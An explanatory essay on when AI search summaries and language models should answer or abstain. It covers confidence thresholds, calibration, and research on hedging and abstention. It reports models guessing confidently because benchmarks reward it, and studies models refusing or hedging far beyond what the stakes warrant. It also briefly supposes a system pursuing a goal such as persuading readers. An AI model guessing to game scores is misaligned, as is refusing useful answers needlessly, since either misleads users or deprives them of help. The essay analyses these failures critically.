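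Matching the hedge to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most people lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. Across these experiments, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

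Search engine users have an advantage because they can check the links below a hedged answer. Villavicencio and colleagues tested a similar setup with 192 people, who each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. Participants could also open links or search the web. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw uncertainty shown as a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

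None of the three uncertainty displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, and scoring each step made them check outside sources less. People may have treated the detailed displays as a substitute for checking.

The poor quality of the scores may partly explain this disappointing result. Villavicencio and colleagues used common methods of estimating uncertainty and deliberately didn't select answers for which the estimates were good. They note that these methods often give high confidence to wrong answers. Misplaced hedges can mislead readers more than a disclaimer, because an answer without a hedge seems safe to trust.

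The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model's wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did. Placement may matter too, because Google hides the end of a long summary behind "Show more", where readers could miss a hedge. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the hedge opened the answer.

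Li and Aral's colour coding is the closest thing to a hedge on individual claims in a search answer. They marked passages in orange if other pages online contradicted them and in green if they had valid sources. They conclude that the colours lowered trust whether or not green was included. But if participants saw the two versions about equally often, the figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, while orange and green together barely changed it. Because participants rated whole answers, the experiment can't show whether they doubted the orange passages and believed the green ones.

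None of these studies followed anyone for more than about a month, and the experiments on warnings tested people in a single session. Over a longer period, people might learn to heed hedges if hedged answers often turn out to be wrong, or stop noticing them if most turn out to be correct. The participants also had little to lose from a mistake, since the medical questions weren't about their own health. A parent with a sick child might check more carefully than the participants did, or might act on the first answer.

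## How sure should a system be before it answers?

Because readers rarely check a summary and warnings help them only a little, much of the protection against wrong answers has to come earlier, when the system decides whether to answer. A system that required certainty would almost never answer, but if it answered every question, it would pass on all its mistakes. How sure it should be depends on how much a right answer would help and how much a wrong one would hurt.

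### A rule for abstaining

Let b be the value of a right answer to the reader and c the cost of a wrong one, and count an abstention as zero. If the system has a probability p of being correct, the average result of answering is:

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Answering is better than abstaining when this figure is above zero, which happens when:

p > c ÷ (b + c)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, and the system should abstain when its probability of being correct is below it. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (b = 1 and c = 9), the threshold is 90%. At that confidence, nine in ten answers are right on average, and the one wrong answer cancels the nine points they gain.

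C. K. Chow set out this rule in 1970 for machines that sort items into categories and can abstain on doubtful cases. Chow penalized abstentions instead of rewarding right answers, but the two methods lead to the same decisions, as Jiang (2026) explains in *Answer or Abstain*. Under Chow's method, a 90% threshold means one error carries the same penalty as ten abstentions. On a yes-or-no question, a threshold of 50% or less never causes an abstention, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

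The threshold rises quickly with the cost of a mistake. The costs below are only illustrations, in multiples of the value of a right answer:

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| When did this film come out? | 1 | 50% |
| What is the dose of this drug? | 99 | 99% |
| Did this named person commit a crime? | 999 | 99.9% |

The confidence threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the value of a correct one. In an emergency, the correct dose may be worth ten times as much to the reader as to someone who is just curious. If the harm from a wrong dose stays at 99, the threshold falls to about 91%. A system should therefore sometimes answer questions about dangerous subjects.

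The threshold applies to each answer separately, so a good average is not enough. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 800 with a 99% chance of being right and 200 with a 59% chance. It gets 910 right, which matches the 91% that Oumi measured for AI Overviews. With b = 1 and c = 9, its answers are worth 910 − (90 × 9) = 100 points. If it answers only the 800 safer questions, it gets 792 right and 8 wrong, for 792 − (8 × 9) = 720 points. If the system can identify the 200 riskier questions, declining to answer them makes the service about seven times as valuable.

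Popular tests have done little to encourage this restraint in language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know". Those tests score a wrong guess no lower than "I don't know", so a model scores best by always guessing, which amounts to a confidence threshold of zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. They would ideally base the deduction on real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the product and its users. The operator of a single product has an easier task because it knows what the product is for and can set different thresholds for different topics.

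### Does a larger audience raise the threshold?

A system should need the same certainty to answer a million people as to answer one. If N people read the same answer, the average result is N × (p × b − (1 − p) × c), where p is the probability that the answer is right, b is the benefit of a right answer to each reader, and c is the harm of a wrong one. A larger N makes the total gain or loss bigger but doesn't change which of the two it is. If 90% is the right threshold for one reader, an operator that raised it to 99% for popular questions would withhold answers that are worth giving to each person who asked.

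This result assumes that each reader's gain or loss doesn't depend on how many others read the answer, and that only the average outcome matters, but neither assumption is always true.

A false accusation is the clearest exception. A shop may lose a customer if one person reads that its owner is a thief, but it may close if the whole town reads it. A larger audience raises the threshold only if the damage grows faster than the number of readers. If ten times as many readers means a hundred times as much damage, the damage per reader rises tenfold. In the earlier example, it would rise from 9 to 90, and the threshold would rise from 90% to about 99%. Damage can also level off, because readers on another continent add little once everyone in town has seen the accusation.

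Some people will object to adding up gains and losses at all, because a small convenience for each of a million readers can then outweigh the ruin of one person, who gains nothing from the answer. Anyone who rejects that tradeoff will want a system to be very sure before it accuses anyone, whatever the size of the audience.

Readers can also do more harm by acting together. A false report that a bank is failing does little damage if one customer believes it, but if thousands withdraw their money on the same day, the bank may fail. Thousands of independent advisers would rarely all make the same mistake about the same bank. Acting together can also make right answers more valuable, as when a whole street leaves before a flood, so this exception isn't always a reason to withhold an answer.

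A shared answer may also last longer because fewer people have a reason to question it. Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduce visits to other websites, where readers might have seen the answer contradicted. If sites close for lack of visitors, later readers will have fewer independent sources to compare.

Faster correction lowers the threshold. If an operator removes a wrong answer after a fraction f of its potential readers have seen it, and shows nothing in its place, the average harm per potential reader is f × c instead of c. With b = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 90% if nobody ever finds the error, about 82% if the operator removes it after half the readers have seen it, and about 47% if the operator removes it after a tenth have. A large audience could push the threshold either way, because it includes more people who might report a mistake, but they are less likely to notice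 one if they all rely on the same summary.

### Rare mistakes that reach everyone

The assumption that only the average matters is harder to judge. Suppose a million people ask the same question and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. Independent errors would mislead about 10,000 people, give or take 100, while a shared error has a 1% chance of misleading all one million. The average is 10,000 in both cases, so the threshold rule treats the two cases alike.

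An operator may still reasonably fear the shared error more, because some harms become much harder to repair as they grow. A country's hospitals might be able to treat 10,000 extra patients but not a million. If the operator counts each wrong answer as twice as harmful when everybody gets it, c rises from 9 to 18 and the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%.

This extra caution makes less sense for ordinary questions, because a search engine answers so many of them that large shared errors are routine. If it answers 10,000 different questions for a million people each, with an independent 1% chance of getting each question wrong, it will make about 100 errors, give or take 10. The total harm is then fairly predictable, and treating each wrong film date as a rare disaster would mostly deprive people of good answers. The extra caution is better kept for questions where one mistake could do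 irreparable damage, and for faults that affect many questions at once.

### Popular answers are cheaper to check

A large audience is a stronger reason to check an answer than to withhold it. An operator can pay an expert to check the answer once and then show it to everyone who asks. If the expert charges $50, the cost per reader is $5 for an answer with ten readers and a hundredth of a cent for one with half a million.

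If the system would have answered without checking, a reliable check prevents wrong answers, which saves (1 − p) × c per reader on average. If it would have abstained, the check lets it give a right answer, which gains p × b on average. With p at 90%, b = 1 and c = 9, either benefit is worth 0.9 points per reader. If a point is worth one cent, the $50 check pays for itself at about 5,600 readers.

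This helps little with rare questions, where Google found most of its early trouble. In May 2024, about two weeks after AI Overviews became available to everyone in the US, Google explained why some of the summaries had been odd. One example was a reply to "How many rocks should I eat?", a question that almost nobody had asked before. Hardly any web pages took the question seriously, but a geological software company's site had republished a satirical article about it, and the summary relied on that article.

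Screenshots of the answer then spread widely, which shows how quickly the answer to a rare question can reach many people. An operator could check an answer when traffic to its question jumps, instead of choosing which answers to check in advance. The first readers would still get the unchecked answer, so the system would also need a sensible confidence threshold for answering questions that nobody has reviewed.

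### Choices between a full answer and silence

The simplest alternative is to show only links. While AI Mode was still an experiment, Google said the feature would generally return ordinary web results if it lacked high confidence in its answer, especially on current events. Google described this as caution for an early test and expected AI Mode to answer more questions as it improved.

Links alone don't tell readers when results may be unreliable, but a search engine can add a warning and still show the results. Around 2022, Google began adding a notice to some searches that said, "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search", with tips such as checking the source. It already showed a different notice for fast-moving news, suggesting that people come back when more sources were available.

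A system can also quote a source instead of writing its own answer. Google's featured snippets do this, which lets the reader see the source and keeps the system from garbling the wording. The source may still be wrong, so Google began checking whether other high-quality sources agreed with the short answer it highlights above some snippets, such as about 8⅓ minutes for how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. Agreement is useful evidence, but it is much weaker if the sources copied one another.

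A partial answer includes only what the system is sure of. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. The birthday is in autumn, so a model that knew only the season could have correctly answered "autumn."

Leaving out doubtful details is especially useful in a long summary. If each claim in a typical 13-claim AI Overview has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the summary has an 88% chance of having no errors. Raising that to 90% would require each claim to have about a 99.2% chance of being right. Errors tend to cluster, so the requirement may be a little lower in practice.

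An operator should not apply the same certainty threshold to every claim. An unnecessary suggestion to call a doctor usually does little harm, but leaving out a necessary one can be dangerous, so a system should need less certainty to include a warning than to state a dose. A system that cut every claim below 99% certainty from a medical summary could remove the warning and keep the dose, which would make the summary more accurate but less safe.

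A system can also hedge, though the experiments with readers suggest that this helps only if it hedges on the doubtful answers. Kalai and colleagues also mention asking the user a question, which suits ambiguous requests. Someone who asks about "phones" may mean landlines, and a system that assumes mobiles could give an accurate answer to the wrong question. A chatbot can ask which the user meant, but a search summary has to guess or cover both.

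Questions with a false premise need a different response, because any direct answer would be misleading. A search for "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln" once produced a featured snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's death. Google trained its systems to recognise such questions better, which cut the number of snippets shown for them by 40%. Removing a snippet takes away the misleading answer but does not correct the false premise.

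When a system is sure that a question's premise is false, it would be more helpful to say so. The correction has to meet the confidence threshold for answering, since wrongly "correcting" a true premise also spreads an error. If the system is unsure, it can say that it found no support for the premise. In August 2026, OpenAI revised its rules to clarify how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

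### What companies say about withholding answers

In May 2024 Google said it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news, "where freshness and factuality are important". It had also refined when they appeared for health questions, without saying how, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions that shouldn't get one. By 2025 Google had loosened its wording on news, saying only that AI Overviews "may not appear" for current events and breaking stories.

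For questions that could affect people's health or finances, Google promised in 2025 to be stricter about sources and, in many cases, to tell people when to seek expert advice. This promise is about answering carefully, and the audits suggest that Google usually answers. Summaries appeared for almost all of the HealthBench questions, and more often for trending searches about health than for those about politics. Answering more health questions could be right if Google is confident enough in its answers, but outsiders can't tell because it publishes no thresholds.

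Google also reported in 2024 that its summaries had broken its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries where they appeared. This figure covers harmful or obscene material, not factual errors. It also counts each unique query once, however many people searched for it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gave examples of "execution errors" that included an incorrect drug dose and false, damaging information about a person that social media might amplify. Its remedies included expressing uncertainty and giving people the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI also cited its hundreds of millions of users as a reason to take the risk of harm seriously. But it wanted people to have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and silence on a dangerous subject would not always meet that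 goal.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is to minimise harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Another is honesty, including about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Neither value specifies how sure a model must be before it gives a drug dose. A model answering one person also usually has no information about how many others are asking the same thing, so the operator has to account for how many people an error could reach.

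Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI merged two kinds of failure, pursuing the wrong goal and making a mistake while pursuing the right one. The distinction matters for abstention because a confidence threshold can catch only the mistakes. A system pursuing the wrong goal, such as persuading readers, could be sure of every fact it gives them.

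Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) regard too much caution as just as real a risk as harm or dishonesty. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, they write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and reject a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind of help.

Another concern is that a narrow rule could have broad effects when Anthropic trains a model on it. A model trained to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to protect itself instead of meeting people's needs. A rule against answering any health question could have a similar effect.

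Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, but they accept that rules make sense when errors are so severe that people need to predict and evaluate what the model will do. Drug doses seem to be such a case. If an operator published a 99% threshold for answers about doses, outsiders could test whether the answers met it much more easily than they could test a promise to use good judgement.

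### The cost of too much silence

Most of the answers that a strict system withholds are correct. If 1,000 answers each have a 95% chance of being right, a system with a 99% threshold withholds all of them, and readers lose about 950 right answers to avoid about 50 wrong ones. If each right answer adds b = 1 point and each wrong one subtracts c = 9, giving all 1,000 answers would have been worth about 950 − 450 = 500 points.

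So far an abstention has counted as zero, but its value depends on what the reader can use instead. If abstaining is worth *a* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*b* + *c*). If the reader still has links worth half a point, the threshold rises from 90% to 95%. That value may be realistic for search, since people who lost AI Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were just as satisfied as those who kept them.

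Notification summaries should meet an even higher standard because a phone can show the original alerts instead. If the alerts are worth 0.9 points, slightly less than a correct summary because they take longer to read, the system should summarize only when it is at least 99% sure the summary is correct.

Silence can also leave people worse off. Someone who gets no answer may turn to a less reliable source, such as a forum or a weaker chatbot. If that source is right with probability q, and the person will believe whichever answer they get, the system should answer whenever p is greater than q. The values of b and c no longer matter, because the person will act on one answer or the other.

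If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and doing nothing scores 0, the threshold for answering is 90%. A system that is 85% sure of a dose would average 0.85 − (0.15 × 9) = −0.5 points by answering, so it should abstain if the reader would otherwise do nothing. But if the reader would instead follow a forum post with a 70% chance of being right, abstaining would average 0.7 − (0.3 × 9) = −2 points. When some readers would follow the post and the rest would do nothing, answering does less harm than abstaining if more than a quarter of them would follow the post.

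An operator could misuse this argument to publish almost anything, since a worse source nearly always exists. The operator would need evidence that readers turn to that source and believe it, and would have to show that a full answer is better than the other choices. If the system is unsure of a dose, a link to the official leaflet would probably be better than both its guess and the forum post.

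## Can a model tell which of its answers are wrong?

To apply the rule for abstaining, a system has to estimate the probability that its answer is right. A 90% threshold won't stop a wrong answer that the system is 95% confident in. Language models have some information about which of their answers are wrong, but they often answer anyway.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores can be good in two separate ways. They are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right. They rank answers well if correct answers usually score higher than wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured ranking by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers.

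A model can have one ability without the other. In this made-up example, two models give the same ten answers, six of them right:

| Answer | Correct? | Model A's confidence | Model B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 99% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 99% |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 98% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | 97% |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 97% |
| 7 | No | 60% | 94% |
| 8 | No | 60% | 94% |
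| 9 | No | 60% | 93% |
| 10 | No | 60% | 93% |

Model A gives each of its ten answers 60% confidence and gets six right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its scores can't help it decide which answers to withhold, because any threshold lets through either all ten or none. Model B scores every right answer above every wrong one, but it is badly calibrated because its average confidence is 96% and it is right only 60% of the time. A 90% threshold would let through all four of its wrong answers.

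Model B is much easier to repair. An operator who checks a sample of its answers will find that those scoring below 95% are wrong, and can move the cutoff there. Converting raw scores into realistic probabilities in this way is called recalibration. It doesn't help with model A, because its right and wrong answers all have the same score.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found both patterns in small models that anyone can download. One common stage of training teaches a model to prefer the replies that judges like better. In four families of models, this stage widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points but hardly changed ranking. Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 7B to state more realistic confidence. In two of three attempts, the model learned to state 29% confidence for almost every answer. That was closer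 to its true accuracy than its earlier near-certainty, but it made the model resemble model A.

A well-calibrated model can still make many mistakes. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Readers who ignore low-confidence warnings would be better off without its answers.

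### Where a confidence score comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the confidence levels models report are often too high. In Moon's tests, nearly all of them were close to 100%, so they were of little use for ranking answers by how likely they were to be right.

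Another method shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability that the model assigns to "True" as its next word, compared with "False". This score, called P(True), varies more finely than a stated percentage, but it isn't yet the probability that the answer is right. When Moon released only the answers with a raw score above 75%, the results were worse than giving no answers at all.

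Recalibration helped. Moon converted the raw scores using answers already marked right or wrong, then applied three thresholds to the same kind of question. At the 50% threshold, the 12 model versions tested answered 46% of questions on average and got 71% of those right. At 75%, they answered 17% and got 82% right, and at 90%, they answered 4% and got 89% right.

But the correction worked poorly on other sets of questions. Moon recalibrated the scores on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and applied them to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. At the 75% threshold, the models answered 29% of the questions and again did worse than if they had answered none. Recalibrating on PopQA and applying the scores to TriviaQA made the models too cautious. This problem arises constantly in a search engine, because people keep asking about things that were not in any earlier sample.

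A third signal is agreement. The operator asks the model the same question several times and withholds the answer if the replies conflict. This works well when the model is guessing, because guesses tend to vary. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, two attempts will agree on it only 4% of the time. But the check can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time, however often the operator repeats the question.

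Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version in February 2026 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the set that Oumi used for AI Overviews. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent and abstained if they weren't. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after the check | Wrong among answers still given |
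|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 37% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some correct answers from every model. Between 13% and 37% of the answers that passed were still wrong. Some may have passed because the model misjudged two different answers as consistent, but the rest were mistakes it made twice.

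Checking whether a model gives the same answer each time is a good way to catch intermittent errors, which reach only some of the people who ask. But it misses errors the model makes every time. This is an awkward weakness in a system with a large audience, because those errors reach everyone who asks. Catching them takes evidence from outside the model, such as a reliable page or a human expert.

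A model's internal workings may offer better signals than its replies. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small open models on a mix of ordinary questions and questions that had no definite answer or lacked the information needed to answer them. It compared how strongly each model leaned towards answering and towards abstaining before it wrote its first word. On average, the lean towards answering was stronger for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one 81% of the time, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

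Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to the order of processing. Parts of the network that promote answering act early, and parts that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read the relevant parts directly made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often. But the classifier only had to spot questions that have no answer, which is easier than a search engine filter's job of spotting wrong answers to questions that have one.

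### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace many errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but a stranger's birthday can't be inferred from other facts. If the date appears only once in the training text, perhaps in an obituary, the model is unlikely to learn it reliably. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that after this stage, a model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

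The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that if many of the things in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. The result doesn't mean that a finished product must make errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. A search engine can also look up the obituary.

Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers compare models by their scores on tests, and most of those tests give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result with two of OpenAI's own models on SimpleQA:

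| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the ordinary test, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess whenever they were unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower score on the ordinary test therefore came from declining to answer more often, and a developer who chose between them by that score would have picked the model that was less accurate when both guessed.

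### Telling a model the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models a test's confidence threshold and scoring rules. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as students do when they know an exam deducts marks. When the scoring is hidden, one model may guess more often than another only because the two make different assumptions about it.

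The 2025 version of their paper deducted points for wrong answers, while the experiments in the 2026 version gave credit for abstaining. The two scales are equivalent, as two steps of arithmetic show for a threshold t:

| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 |
| After subtracting t from each score | 1 − t | 0 | −t |
| After dividing each score by 1 − t | 1 | 0 | −t ÷ (1 − t) |

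At a threshold t of 75%, the first scale gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and the last gives 1, 0 and −3. Subtracting 0.75 from every score on the first scale and then dividing by 0.25 produces the last scale, and neither step changes which choice has the higher average. On the first scale, answering earns p on average, where p is the probability that the answer is right, and abstaining earns t. On either scale, then, a model should answer when p is greater than t.

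The choice of scale affects how large a difference looks. At a 90% threshold, a gap of 0.01 points on the first scale becomes 0.1 on the last, so a small improvement can look impressive if a study reports only the larger number.

Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions with confidence thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At 50%, all four scored better than they would have by never answering, but at 75% and 90% they all scored worse. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the 75% threshold must therefore have been right, and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold.

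### Do models follow the threshold or the wording?

A model may also abstain more just because its instructions mention abstaining, whatever threshold they give. Moon tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%.

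With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but this can't be the whole explanation, because without the line there was plenty of room and the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. Even with no threshold or scoring rule, adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

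Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that abstains on a question when the threshold is 50% should also abstain at 90%, unless changing the threshold changes its confidence. Yet one version violated this rule on 40% of questions, and the average was 13.5%.

In another test, Moon removed the need to estimate confidence by telling the model the probability that its answer was right. If the figure is 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at a 50% threshold and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. So poor confidence estimates can't be the only problem. But some models seemed to weigh their own view of the answer against the stated figure, so the test doesn't fully isolate the failure to apply the rule.

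These results hold only partly for larger models. Moon tested eight more open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rates by −0.6 to +4.8 points. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better when told the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

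The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the threshold, so they don't seem to share the small models' near-total insensitivity to it. But Moon cites other studies in which large models responded weakly or used the wrong cutoff for abstaining. In one, OpenAI's older GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. All of these experiments used questions with short or multiple-choice answers, which are simpler than a search summary with a dozen claims.

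An operator can't judge a system's caution from how often it abstains, because a system can withhold 91% of its answers without adjusting to the stakes. The operator needs to check whether abstention rises with the threshold and whether the remaining answers are right often enough. An operator who applies the threshold outside the model doesn't have to rely on the model to follow it, and some methods for doing this come with a statistical guarantee.

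### Training models to abstain

Training might work if instructions aren't enough. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A further version, trained on four thresholds, got the order right, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%.

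More worryingly, both versions lost nearly all the caution that training had added when they were told to be brief. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions they answered at the 75% threshold rose to about 93%. The first version had been answering 1%. Companies often adjust the instructions that their products give to a model, and a harmless-looking change of style could have the same effect, so they would need to retest abstention after every such change.

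Terven and colleagues compared training the model itself with training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. They used Qwen3-14B and thresholds of 65% and 85%. Rewarding the model for right answers and penalising it for wrong ones brought no consistent gain. The selector, a second copy of the model trained on 8,000 marked answers, did better.

On TriviaQA, a filter based on recalibrated P(True) scores showed answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector showed answers to 30.9% of questions, and only 14.5% of those answers were wrong. It had therefore learned to rank answers better, which recalibrating the old scores could not have done. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the selector beat the filter but still did worse than never answering. As with Moon's recalibrated scores, success on one set of questions did not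 guarantee success on another.

### How often leading models guess

The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models' factual knowledge with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. The benchmark includes a measure of guessing, which the company calls the hallucination rate:

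guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The bottom half of the fraction covers every question that the model didn't get right. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions, and not that 59% of its answers were wrong. The figures for late 2026 differ greatly:

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort | 59% |
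| Claude Opus 5.5, at maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort | 4% |

The Gemini figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The Claude figure comes from the company's October 2026 post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

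A model that never answered would have a guessing rate of 0%, so a low rate alone does not make a model useful. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that out of 100 questions, Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong, while Opus got about 65 right and 17 wrong. Leaving out partial answers, between 7% and 8% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with about 21% for Opus.

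Opus gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, Carbon's answers are worth about 59 − (5 × 9) = 14 points and Opus's about 65 − (17 × 9) = −88. This comparison may understate Opus's score, since Opus might abstain more if told that mistakes were this harmful. The questions are also deliberately hard, so the error rates don't apply to everyday searches.

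A model can guess far less often without becoming much more knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. That test used an earlier version of the benchmark, so GPT-6.2 Astra's later rate of 59% doesn't necessarily mean the problem got worse.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that researchers should always report abstention rates alongside accuracy, separately for each kind of problem. It also warns against counting a refusal to help with something dangerous as an "I don't know." A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still be able to answer correctly.

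### Right once or right every time

Most tests use one wording of each question, but thousands of people will word the same question in many ways. A score from one attempt at each question estimates how many people get a right answer, but not how many questions the model answers correctly for everyone who asks them.

Suppose people ask a system 100 popular questions equally often, and 3% of its replies are wrong. If it gets three of the questions wrong every time, it misinforms everyone who asks those three and always answers the other 97 correctly. If the errors are spread evenly over 15 questions, one in five people who ask any of those 15 will get a wrong answer, and the other 85 questions are always answered correctly. A test that tries each question once would give a score of about 97% in both cases. To tell them apart, testers need to ask each question repeatedly and in several wordings.

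Before showing a summary for a popular search, an operator could ask the model several versions of the question and withhold the summary if the answers conflict. This would catch many errors that depend on the wording, but not a mistake the model repeats in every version.

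## Can an operator cap the share of wrong answers shown?

An operator can filter answers outside the model by giving each one an uncertainty score and showing only those that score below a cut-off. If the operator picks the cut-off by testing it on answers people have already marked right or wrong, it can get a statistical guarantee that no more than, say, 1% of the shown answers are wrong. But the guarantee holds only while new questions resemble the ones in the test.

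### Choosing a cut-off

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple method, similar to the earlier *COIN* (2025):

1. Take a random sample of questions, have the model answer them, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Score each answer for uncertainty. In their experiments, the model answered each question ten times, and the score rose with the disagreement in meaning among the replies.
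3. List the possible cut-offs before looking at the marks.
4. For each cut-off, count the sample answers that it would show and the errors among them, and calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate.
5. Keep the cut-off that shows the most answers with a limit no higher than the cap. If none qualifies, withhold every answer.

The upper limit allows for luck in the sample. If the true error rate were at the 95% limit, a sample with so few errors would turn up only 5% of the time, so the true rate is unlikely to be higher. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) tested what happens without this allowance by choosing the cut-off that let through the most answers while keeping the sample's error rate under a 15% cap. On the held-out questions, the error rate exceeded the cap in 61% to 72% of random splits of the data, depending on the model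 and dataset. With an exact upper limit, that happened in only 1% to 3% of splits.

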